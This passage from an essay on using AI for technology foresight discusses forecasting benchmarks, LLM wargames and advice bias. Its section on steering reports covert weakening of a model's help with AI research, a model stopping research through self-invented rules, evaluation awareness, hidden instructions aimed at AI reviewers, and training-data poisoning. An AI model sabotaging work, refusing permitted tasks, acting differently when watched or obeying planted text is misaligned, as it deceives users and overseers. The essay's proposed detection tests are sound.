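The amount of uranium needed mattered to strategy only through two thresholds, which were whether an aircraft could carry the bomb and whether a country could make one before the war ended. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt describing a uranium bomb that might be too heavy for aircraft and would arrive in a port by boat. Such a weapon would mainly threaten places near deep water, and a navy could search ships for it. The amount needed was larger than even the MAUD Committee's figure, yet American aircraft could carry the bombs of 1945, which were ready before the war with Japan ended. Frisch and Peierls had therefore underestimated the amount by much more than a factor of twenty, but their estimate was still on the right side of both thresholds.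 Anyone writing a report on a candidate field can make the same check by finding the value at which a conclusion would change and comparing it with the estimate's plausible range.

Their conclusions about the industrial effort were less accurate. They thought that a plant for separating uranium could be small enough to escape notice, and that separation might take only several months. One of the American plants in Tennessee was among the largest buildings in the world, and the first test came four years after the MAUD Committee's report. Both errors made a secret German bomb look more likely than it was, and Germany never came close to building one. The recommendation to start work still held, because it depended only on the possibility that Germany might succeed.

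They also doubted whether Britain would use a weapon that killed so many civilians. In July 1945 the British government agreed to its use against Japan.

### From a capability to its consequences

Suppose research in a candidate field could lead to sensors that detect submerged submarines from hundreds of kilometres away. Six countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines because an enemy that cannot find the submarines cannot destroy them in a first strike. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. The new sensors could make these weapons vulnerable to a first strike.

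The first step is to list who would gain the capability, at what cost and how soon. If the sensors need a network across the seabed, only a few rich navies could build one, and it would take them years. If a cheap drone can carry a sensor, dozens of countries could have such drones soon after the first country does. The list should have separate entries for the inventor, rivals who copy the invention and anyone who could buy it, because these groups can gain the capability decades apart.

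The next question is whether the capability favours attack or defence. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis suggested asking how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. The atomic bomb clearly favoured attack, because no amount of spending on shelters would have been enough. Sensors that detect submarines are harder to classify. They destroy nothing themselves and would help a country guard its coast, but they would also help it find and sink the other side's missile submarines at the start of a war, which favours whoever strikes first.

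The next step is to trace the responses and counter-responses. The threatened country could build quieter submarines, release decoys or cut the sensors' cables, and the owner of the sensors would counter each of these. Bostrom's ladder of arguments about funding nanotechnology shows that such a sequence can reverse a recommendation repeatedly. A practical stopping point is when another round would not change what the reader should do now.

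Finally, write the result as a chain of events and mark which links depend on which. For the sensors, one chain might be:

1. The sensors work at a useful range in the open ocean.
2. A navy deploys enough of them to track another country's submarines continuously.
3. The other country fails to find an affordable countermeasure.
4. Its government concludes that a first strike could destroy its missiles.
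5. It prepares to launch the missiles as soon as its radars report an attack, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Each link here sounds likely. If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. So a story in which every step is probable is itself improbable. The general rule is

P(whole chain) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

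where every factor after the first assumes that the earlier links have already happened. Multiplying 0.8 by itself is only correct if knowing about the earlier links would not change anyone's estimate of the later ones, and in strategy it usually would.

A shared cause can make the whole chain more likely. Suppose the signal that the sensors detect is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong signal would make the sensors easier to build, cheaper to deploy and harder to evade, and it would alarm the other government more. Suppose each of the five links has a probability of 0.95 if the signal is strong and 0.65 if it is weak. Each link still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the chain has a probability of (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) / 2 = 0.44, compared with 0.8⁵ = 0.33 if the links were independent.

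Earlier links can also make a later one less likely. If the first two happen, the other country will probably spend heavily on countermeasures, so the probability of the third might fall to 0.5. The probability of the whole chain would then be 0.20.

| Assumption | Chance of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.8 for every link, independent | 0.33 |
| 0.8 for every link overall, with the shared cause | 0.44 |
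| 0.8 for every link except the third, which falls to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 for every link, independent | 0.59 |
| 0.7 for every link, independent | 0.17 |

The last two rows show how a small bias compounds. An analyst who is ten percentage points too confident about every link reports a probability of 0.59 when the correct figure is 0.33.

If a report gives only the five separate figures of 0.8, the chance of the whole chain could be anything from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the five events always happen together, and 0 if there are five equally likely futures and a different link fails in each. The solution is to ask, in order, how likely each link is if the earlier ones hold, for example "If a navy has deployed the sensors, how likely is it that the other country finds no countermeasure?" The answers already take shared causes into account.

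The total also covers only one route to higher alert. A government might put its missiles on higher alert for other reasons, such as better missile defences on the other side. If two independent routes each have a 0.33 chance of leading to higher alert, the chance that at least one does is 0.55. A report that multiplies the probabilities along a single chain will therefore tend to underestimate the likelihood of the final consequence.

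An official can't work out what to do from a probability of 0.33 alone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) criticise forecasts in general for this reason in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Language models wrote most of its first draft. The report recommends asking how the odds would change under different policies. In the submarine example, halving the probability of any one link halves the total, so the official can look for the link that is easiest to weaken. An agreement about alert levels might weaken the fifth link without anybody having to give up the sensors. Sarma and colleagues also point out that defence planners prepare for some unlikely events because the consequences would be so serious. Frisch and Peierls reasoned in the same way about a German bomb.

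### Forecasting one link at a time

Forethought's design sketches from February 2026 describe two AI tools that could do parts of this work. The simpler one answers single questions about the future. For example, a user might ask how good British AI will be in two years, which is too vague to forecast. The tool proposes several precise versions of the question and selects a few, perhaps with the user's help. For each version, a model trained for forecasting looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other relevant information and gives a probability. The tool then explains the results and warns where the precise questions differ from the original.

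Forethought thinks developers could already build a basic version. Forecasting also gives models a clear signal to learn from, because the answers eventually become known. But Forethought warns that language models are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to detect when a question is unfamiliar. Some of the most important questions are unfamiliar in this way, since past frequencies help least with them.

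*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) examines where AI agents' forecasts go wrong. Its test, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025, including court cases, regulation, markets and diplomacy. The agents research each question in a frozen archive of about 15 million web documents, so they cannot look up what happened.

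An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the four commercial models, with a Brier score of 0.131, and Grok 4.20 did worst, with 0.165. The paper's breakdown of these scores implies that a forecaster who always gave the overall share of yes outcomes as the probability would have scored about 0.20, so all four agents did considerably better than the base rate. FutureSearch then built a stronger system, using methods such as averaging repeated runs and correcting for known biases. On the questions that both answered, it scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130. An error of d in the probability adds d² to the expected Brier score, so the gap of 0.011 is about the penalty for being ten percentage points off on every question.

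Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, half of them its least accurate and half those where it trailed the stronger system most. The experts considered most of these forecasts good despite the results, but found serious errors of reasoning in 24. Some of these errors were technical, such as showing that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lowering the probability of a milder version too. The others came from misjudging political and business leaders' incentives or whether they would do what they had announced.

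One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would call a new national strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union was already holding a two-week warning strike. Its president had said that the next strike would be total, with "no going back", but also that the union would meet to decide on any further strike. The Opus agent gave a 72 percent chance of a new strike. It read the second statement but left it out of its final reasoning, and treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. The stronger system gave 30 percent, partly because talks had made progress and the union usually gives the government several weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended the warning strike after nine days and signed an agreement in December that included a 40 percent pay increase.

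Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse. The Opus agent estimated a 30 percent chance because the house had repeatedly scheduled the vote without holding it. The house passed the bill on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit, where the government wanted an achievement to present. None of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. On a second run, the agent found the connection but still estimated only a 35 percent chance.

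A single outcome can't show that a 72 percent forecast was wrong, but the records of what the agent read and ignored are better evidence of a fault. The reviewers kept only errors that the agent repeated in a second run and did not look for cases where it was right for bad reasons, so the figure of 24 may understate the problem.

These mistakes are damaging in consequence chains because the later links are almost entirely governments responding to one another. If a government threatened to put its missiles on high alert unless a rival removed its sensors, an agent with this weakness would probably take the threat at face value. It might also overlook an election or a summit that gave the government a reason to settle.

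The stronger system's explanations gave prominence to reasons it might be wrong in 38 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the Opus agent. The difference may partly reflect the fixed structure that FutureSearch gave its explanations, and nobody has shown that discussing these reasons caused the better scores. Still, asking a system to include them takes little effort.

Bench to the Future 2 covers events within about ten weeks, in a world where the technology is already familiar. Questions about strategic consequences are conditional and take the form "if this technology exists, what will that government do?" Liptay and colleagues left conditional questions for a later version and expect them to be considerably harder.

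### Simulating the whole story

Forethought's other tool simulates an entire scenario many times. The user describes a situation and a possible action. The tool then works as follows:

1. It identifies the main actors and forces, and researches them if necessary.
2. It moves forward in time, with language models deciding what each actor does, like players in a role-playing game.
3. Another model, the "game master", judges what effect the decisions have.
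4. The tool repeats the simulation hundreds of times.
5. It looks for patterns in the results and reports how often each outcome occurred, which moments made the difference and what would have changed under another policy.

Simulation has an advantage over multiplying five numbers because the simulated actors can respond in ways the analyst did not list, and because shared causes affect all the links in a run without anyone having to calculate their effects.

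Forethought's main worry is validation. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and until then people can mistake a coherent story for an accurate one. Forethought suggests running the tool on historical situations and comparing its near-term results with other forecasts, but says that neither test would be conclusive. It is especially concerned about the game master, because a systematic bias in the game master's judgements would affect everything that follows.

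Repeating the simulation doesn't reduce such a bias. Suppose 30 percent of 400 runs end in war. The random error is only about two percentage points, so the result is a precise estimate of how often the models write a story that ends in war. But if the game master exaggerates how often a blockade leads to shooting, it will do so in all 400 runs, and the true probability of war could be 5 percent.

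Detailed stories also mislead experienced people. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. A simulation tool can make its scenarios seem more likely than they are in the same way, because it gives a reason for each event.

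Military planners call exercises of this kind wargames, and several experiments have tested how language models play them. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model governed eight invented countries while another model described the effects of their actions. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

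*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how models and 214 national security experts responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' decisions broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions, in ways that depended on the model and the instructions. When the models acted out a discussion within a team, the simulated players hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the decisions. This is a serious problem for tracing consequences, because the point of simulating several governments is that they would respond differently.

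Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite several severe crises. Payne designed the simulated crises to be dangerous, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Even so, an official who used these models to estimate the fifth link in the submarine chain should expect the figure to be too high.

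Simulations could still be useful to the people who read them. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes a relevant experiment by Kanis and colleagues on how people think through a strategic problem with and without a language model. People with the model considered more factors but thought less deeply about each, and their foresight did not improve.

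In the survey of 167 foresight experts described in the opening section, two-thirds used AI, and 63 percent of those users applied it to developing scenarios. But the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that only 10 percent named scenario development as a main benefit, while 39 percent named saving time. Most used AI for summaries and first drafts, a smaller group used it to challenge their own ideas, and very few had built it into the whole process. Some complained that checking the output could turn the exercise into an audit. The survey collected opinions and did not test anyone's scenarios against events.

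### Can AI do strategy?

Strategy researchers disagree about whether better tools would solve these problems. Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) debate the question in the same special issue. They mostly discuss companies, but their arguments also apply to governments.

Felipe Csaszar, who ran the Kickstarter contest described earlier, says that AI can do strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. A chess program improves because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no comparable signal. He wants researchers to create one using prediction tasks with known outcomes, such as how a product launch turns out; expert ratings of plans by people and AI; and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. In his design, one model proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers, while the system searches far more options than people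 could consider.

Teppo Felin, who co-wrote the paper on the Wright brothers, says that AI cannot do strategy. He repeats the objection that models only recombine the past, and adds that they learn what works on average, whereas strategy depends on what one particular actor sees and others don't. As evidence he cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools. These investors became better at picking companies that resembled earlier successes, but less likely to fund the unusual ones that became rare, enormous hits. He also cites a study by Gius in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds more widely, Csaszar's plan to combine the views of many simulated experts would lose valuable information by averaging away their disagreement.

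The study of investors is the most relevant evidence for anyone working on candidate fields, because these are unusual cases almost by definition. But it covers investors' use of statistical tools, and a system that writes out causal arguments might have different faults, such as tending to give fashionable advice.

Felin's other example is weaker. Researchers in Zurich have trained language models only on texts from before certain dates, such as 1913. Felin says these models merely repeat the dominant beliefs of their time, but he cites no experiment that scored their forecasts. It would be worth asking the 1913 model how aircraft would change war, then comparing its answers with what happened and with what officers wrote at the time. Forethought proposes a similar use of models with historical cutoffs, to find out which scenario-building methods are most informative about later events.

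Karim Lakhani, of Harvard Business School, thinks the critics compare AI with an ideal strategist who doesn't exist. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed 49 percent of cavities and saw cavities in 31 percent of cases where there were none. The comparison with real experts is fair, but researchers could calculate those percentages only because someone could check which teeth were decayed. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes the related point that training a model for large, innovative decisions would require examples of right answers, and it isn't clear what those would be.

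The special issue's introduction proposes that organisations will hand decisions to AI when they can score the decisions often, limit or reverse the damage from mistakes, say what a good result would be, and hold somebody responsible. Automated pricing in a shop meets all four conditions. Advice on whether to start a race for submarine sensors meets hardly any of them, because the results take decades, a race is hard to call off and people disagree about what would count as success. Csaszar himself would keep people in charge where the stakes are high and the feedback is weak. On questions like this about candidate fields, he and Felin would therefore give AI rather similar jobs, despite their dispute over its potential.

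Csaszar's programme can still improve parts of the analysis. Some links in a chain have early signs that a tester can score within a year, such as whether a navy pays for a trial or a rival starts a programme of countermeasures. But developers may train systems on the questions that resolve quickly, and a system could then become excellent at predicting next year's naval budgets while remaining poor at predicting how a frightened government behaves.

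### If the exercise matters more than the document

Many scenario planners would say that a scenario should be judged by the discussion it prompts rather than by its accuracy. They often begin by getting senior people to state the future they take for granted, and then build plausible alternatives that contradict it. Discussing these alternatives is supposed to help people notice their assumptions and think about what they would do if one failed.

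AI would then have a modest role. Staff at OECD OPSI, the organisation's unit for innovation in government, have used it to write scenarios for strategy meetings, but call the technique experimental and unproven. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a manufacturer whose planning stories mostly assumed business as usual. The company used AI to turn them into a vivid account of a year-long blockade, and its executives then invested in local suppliers. A researcher involved said AI supplied "the rough clay very quickly", and that the value came from shaping it with the people who would have to live with the results. Sarma and colleagues agree that part of a forecast's value comes from the work of making it.

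If they are right, a system that delivers a finished report has automated the part that mattered least. But the claim needs its own evidence. The manufacturer's executives changed their minds, which shows that the story was persuasive but not that the investment was wise. A vivid story about the wrong danger might have persuaded them just as well. Researchers could test the claim by giving some teams a finished AI scenario, having others build their own with AI's help, and then putting all the teams through a simulated crisis that none of the scenarios had described.

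The Frisch–Peierls memorandum is a partial counterexample. British officials had taken no part in the reasoning, yet a few typed pages were enough to start a programme. The American response fits the scenario planners' view better. The MAUD Committee sent its reports to Lyman Briggs, the director of the American uranium committee, who locked them in his safe without showing them to the other members. In August 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. According to the Nuclear Museum, his meetings with the committee and with leading American scientists finally got the American bomb effort going.

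## Bias, flattery and deliberate steering in the system's advice

The American physicists whom Oliphant met in 1941 could check the case for a bomb themselves, but an official who receives an AI system's report on a candidate field usually can't do the same. Some of the worst faults can't be found by reading the report. Every sentence can be clear and accurate, yet the report may recommend a field mainly because it is fashionable or because the official seemed to hope for that answer. Finding such faults requires changing the system's inputs to see whether its advice changes, or comparing many reports.

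### Familiar subjects and fashionable advice

Language models learn from text that covers some subjects often and others rarely. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper in *Strategy Science*, attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of models to their sensitivity to these differences in frequency, and places novel science among the tasks that suit them least.

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, looked for the effect in economics. In a project at the University of Zurich, AI agents write complete economics papers, from downloading the data to drafting the text. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compares papers in pairs, and the pool includes some by human authors from leading journals. Zampa wanted to know whether papers did better in crowded areas of research. He compared each abstract with about 1.67 million other economics abstracts, found the 100 most similar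 and calculated

support = average of exp((s − 1) / τ)

where s is a neighbour's similarity to the paper (1 means identical) and τ controls how fast the weight falls as similarity drops. With τ = 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 has a weight of 0.37 and one with similarity 0.7 only 0.05, so a paper needs many close neighbours to score well.

Among the AI papers, an increase of one standard deviation in support was associated with 45 more Elo points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 83), a modest advantage that would win 56 percent of contests against an otherwise equal paper. Among the human papers, the increase was 11 points (−34 to 56). Zampa suspects that the agents really write better papers on well-covered subjects, because a judge biased towards familiar topics should have favoured them in the human papers too.

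The argument is sensible, but there were only 41 human papers, and their interval easily includes 45. The two groups' Elo ratings do not differ significantly in the statistical sense, but their scores do on a more cautious measure that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive and wants judges that are not language models. If he is right, reports on candidate fields will tend to be worse than the same system's reports on established ones, because a candidate field by definition has few neighbours.

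Models show a similar bias in business advice, which Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) named "trendslop". According to Rogelberg's *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026), they had seven models choose between two strategies in 15,000 simulations, such as whether a company should use technology to replace its workers or to support them. The researchers expected the answers to vary if the models were responding to the details of each case, but the models usually clustered around the same fashionable option. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

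Seven models may agree because one option really is better for most companies. Testers can check this by writing pairs of cases that pose the same decision, with details that experts agree favour option A in one case and option B in the other. If a system picks A in 90 percent of the cases that favour A and 80 percent of those that favour B, the details moved its choice by ten points out of a possible hundred, even if its reports discuss them thoroughly.

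Hiding names is another way to test for this. Choi, in *전략적 의사결정에서 LLM의 편향과 유연성 탐색*, built six scenarios from Tesla's history and gave them to models with and without the company's name. The models favoured technology leadership too heavily, and their choices shifted when the name appeared. A tester could do the same with a candidate field by replacing "quantum" with a plain description of what the device does. Some of the shift may be legitimate, because a name also carries information. Masking also fails if the description is so distinctive that the model recognises the field.

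### Agreeing with the person who asks

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. As a result, models tend to agree with users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 a team at Anthropic found that AI assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The company said this was partly because it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

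A more capable model may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested models on organisational analysis and found a trade-off between their analytical ability and their resistance to influences other than evidence. The paper attributes this to the models' sophistication, which helps them analyse a case accurately but also makes them easier to sway. But it also traces such biases to training objectives, which developers could in principle change.

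Leaving one's own view out of a question is a sensible precaution, but the wording can still hint at the preferred answer. If a navy's research office asks for "an assessment of the potential" of sensors that detect submarines, the phrase suggests that the office would like to hear they have some.

The standard test uses opposed framings. The tester asks the same question in separate sessions, once with a remark that a respected colleague expects the field to succeed by 2035, once with a remark that the colleague expects it to fail, and once with no remark. Each version needs perhaps 20 runs, because answers vary even when the prompt is the same. If the average estimates are 60, 30 and 45 percent respectively, reversing the colleague's supposed opinion shifts the estimate by 30 percentage points. The remark should contain no reasons, since a good forecaster ought to respond to reasons.

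A variation is to ask for the probability that the field will arrive by 2035 and, in a separate session, the probability that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent. A system that gives 65 and 60 tends to agree with whichever statement it is given. LLaMA 3.3, which answered yes to nearly every claim in CUSP, might well fail this test.

Neither version can detect an error that stays the same however the question is worded. A model that overrates fashionable fields could give 70 percent under all three framings, and readers could mistake that consistency for independence.

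### Persuasive whether or not it is true

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that readers would notice when a report is persuading them with bad evidence. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

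The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different type of persuader or model. The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims for 75 percent. This difference isn't strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because there were only 13 averages and the two counts naturally rise together. More worryingly, participants' impressions of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the share of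 claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

These were conversations of about 14 minutes with paid survey participants, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. An expert who spends a week with a report and its sources should be harder to mislead. But a 30-page report can contain hundreds of claims, and most officials will check very few.

An agency could measure the problem on its own staff. It would commission two reports of equal length on the same candidate field, one arguing for funding it and one against, and give each to a random half of the readers. All readers would estimate the probability of success before and after reading. If both reports move their readers a long way in opposite directions, the agency has learned that a confident report of that length can persuade its staff of either conclusion. The experiment can't show which conclusion is right. An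 easy precaution against being persuaded this way is to ask for the five claims that matter most and verify those before reading the rest.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

A system could also slant its advice deliberately. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a model may learn an aim that its developers didn't intend, such as avoiding conclusions that would lead people to restrict it. It could slant a report on AI regulation without lying, by describing the drawbacks of regulation in detail and the benefits briefly.

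The best-documented case of hidden shading was a deliberate choice by the developer. For the first two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic weakened the model's help with building advanced language models without warning users when this affected their requests. The possible methods included altering the user's request and adjusting the model's internal activity. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports the company's estimate that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. The document released with the model described the limits, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's reason, a concern about speeding up rival developers who might have weaker safeguards. After protests, Anthropic apologised and promised to make such limits visible, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports.

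A general audit would probably have missed this. If 0.03 percent of requests are affected, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 26 percent chance of including an affected request (1 − 0.9997^1000). The tester has to guess where a motive might exist and look there. Here, the tester could have given the model two equally difficult engineering tasks, one for training a language model and one for training a weather model, and compared the quality of its help. Anyone who uses an AI system to assess candidate fields in AI has an obvious reason to run such a comparison, since the system's developer has a commercial interest in AI.

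In November 2026, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. Anthropic denied it and attributed part of the problem to excessive caution, in which the model follows rules it made up during a long task. The accusations remain unproven, but in the company's tests, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 percent of medium-difficulty sessions on open research tasks. A user who receives a weak analysis can't tell from that one case whether the cause is caution, incompetence or intent.

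Asking the model won't settle it either. The start-up founder Drew Breunig points out in Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* that chatbots nearly always apologise when accused, even when they made the right choice.

Developers do look for deception that nobody intended. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, but still poor at it. Two months earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

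These findings bear only loosely on research advice. They show that developers can't rule out concealed aims, but they don't show a model slanting a strategic analysis for its own ends. They also give little evidence of how easy such slanting would be to catch. When an agent breaks a rule in a computer system, there is usually a log of what it did. But a slanted report may contain only true statements, questionably emphasized, and human experts often write such reports without any hidden aim.

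### Planted and careless sources

Even an honest system can pass on someone else's deception. False material can reach it through training data, web searches or user-supplied documents. Candidate fields are especially exposed because so little has been published about them. Three fake papers would have little effect among the many thousands on gene editing, but added to a field with a dozen papers, they would make up a fifth of the literature. A rival government might consider planting them a cheap way to misdirect another country's research budget.

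Errors and fake papers in the scientific literature can distort a system's advice even when nobody intends to steer it. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase seems to have arisen when software scanned a 1950s paper and joined words from two neighbouring columns, and a translation error may have helped it spread. It has since appeared in about 20 scientific papers, and researchers found that several language models had picked it up. A system used to find neglected techniques could easily list it as a candidate field. Companies that sell fake papers cause the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 papers from its Hindawi journals, and software that looks for growing topics would have counted many of them as growth.

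Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers that told AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict, often in white text. Less blatant cues can also distort AI reviews. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added misleading details to academic papers and asked models to review them. A prestigious affiliation, such as MIT or a "Nobel Lab", consistently made the models' judgements worse. In separate tests, changing the position of the options lowered GPT-4o's results by 8 percent.

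Attackers can also tamper with training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About the same number was enough for a small model and for one about 20 times larger. The researchers didn't try to make a model subtly overrate one technology, which is a more complicated goal.

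To test for dependence on weak sources, an analyst can rerun the analysis without one research group's documents, and repeat this for each group in turn. If the estimate drops from 40 to 10 percent without one group's papers, someone should contact that group or try to repeat its result before anyone acts on the estimate. The drop doesn't prove that the papers are fake, because real discoveries also start in one laboratory. The test also misses a campaign that spreads false claims across several apparently unrelated groups, and it can't remove what the model learned in training.

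A stricter test is to insert a false paper into a private copy of the archive and check whether the system flags it. The test should use forgeries of varying quality, because a system that rejects a paper with impossible numbers may still accept one with plausible numbers and an invented laboratory.

### Planted cases, rival developers and blind readers

The same idea works for complete reports. Testers can mix proposals already known to be sound or unsound into a system's ordinary work. The Triton mouthpiece would be too easy to recognise, but a disguised version that extracts a different gas from a different liquid would need the same calculation. The set must include some sound proposals because otherwise a system that rejects everything would get full marks. Unpublished laboratory results make good test cases because no model can have had access to them.

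A system that catches the fault in all 20 cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent (0.86^20 is about 0.05). The cases also cover only faults that the testers thought of.

Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of this awareness to a choice the audited model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The same piece criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which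 direction. Planted cases should therefore look exactly like routine requests. Even then, a good result applies only to situations that the model takes to be similar.

Using models from different developers helps most against steering by a single developer. A hidden limit like the one in Fable 5 would show up as an unexplained gap between Claude and its competitors on one kind of task, though the gap alone wouldn't show which system is at fault. Agreement between models can also be misleading, because several models that share a bias offer much less protection than their number suggests. The models in the trendslop study came from several developers but still favoured the same strategies, since they had learned from much the same text.

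Blind comparison with human reports can show whether a system is worse than the people it would replace. Experts and the system receive the same brief, an editor gives the reports the same length and layout, and reviewers grade them without knowing who wrote which. The Zurich economics project makes a similar comparison using an AI judge. Human papers averaged 1743 Elo points and AI papers 1263, which means the human paper should win about 94 percent of contests. However, the human papers came from top journals, and the judge's training data may have included them, so ordinary or rejected human papers would make a fairer comparison.

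Blind reviewers can't see faults they share with the authors. If everybody in a profession overrates the same technology, the human and AI reports will both recommend it and both get good grades. Reviewers may also reward persuasive writing. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, expert ratings of ideas poorly predicted how well the finished projects turned out. Blind grades are therefore most useful when reviewers must also list specific errors that another person can verify.

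### Better informed or more alike

Some people think that AI advisers would improve public judgement despite these problems. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay by a developer of decision-analysis tools, compares them with the commentators people rely on today, who often owe their popularity to marketing. It argues that developers could plausibly build advisers about twice as effective as the best human intellectuals, and safer to take advice from. It suggests checking arguments for consistency, demanding detailed reasons for surprising claims, and comparing answers from models of different sizes. The essay has little data behind its opinion, but the comparison with humans is fair. Human advisers also flatter their employers, and they are harder to test by repeating a question because they remember their earlier answers.

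Hackenburg and colleagues also see some grounds for hope, because cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners compete with richer opponents, and conversations full of facts could leave people better informed if the facts are right. In their studies, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Whether AI improves public debate depends on what it replaces, and much political advocacy is already misleading.

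They worry that influence could flow to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them. A developer could decide which positions its model promotes, and giving users equal access wouldn't prevent that. Reassuringly, the effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the average shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the experimental conversations were brief, and a ministry that consults the same system every day gets continual reinforcement.

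Zampa worries about the supply of original researchers. If AI agents are best at extending established work, institutions may hire fewer junior people to do it, and those people might later have started something new. He says this is a possibility that his results don't establish. The early evidence on individuals is mixed. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students in which help from a language model increased the number of alternatives they generated, though the title suggests it also made them less focused on strategy.

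The greatest danger for technology foresight may be that many governments ask a few similar models which fields to watch and receive similar lists. Even if each list is better than what the government's own staff would have produced, the fields missing from all of them could get no attention anywhere. An agency could guard against this by reserving part of its budget for fields that the models ranked low but at least one informed person is prepared to defend.

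## Testing a system's track record

An agency that wants to plan around a system's rankings should first find out how often the system has been right. In a *back-test*, the tester picks a past date, withholds everything published since then and scores the system's forecasts against what happened next. In a *prospective test*, the tester records the system's forecasts before anybody knows the outcomes. A back-test can give results the same day, but information from after the chosen date easily leaks into it. A prospective test is much harder to spoil, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes.

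### How back-tests leak

Suppose a tester wants to know how a system would have judged new technologies at the start of 2026. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a model whose training data ends before that date.
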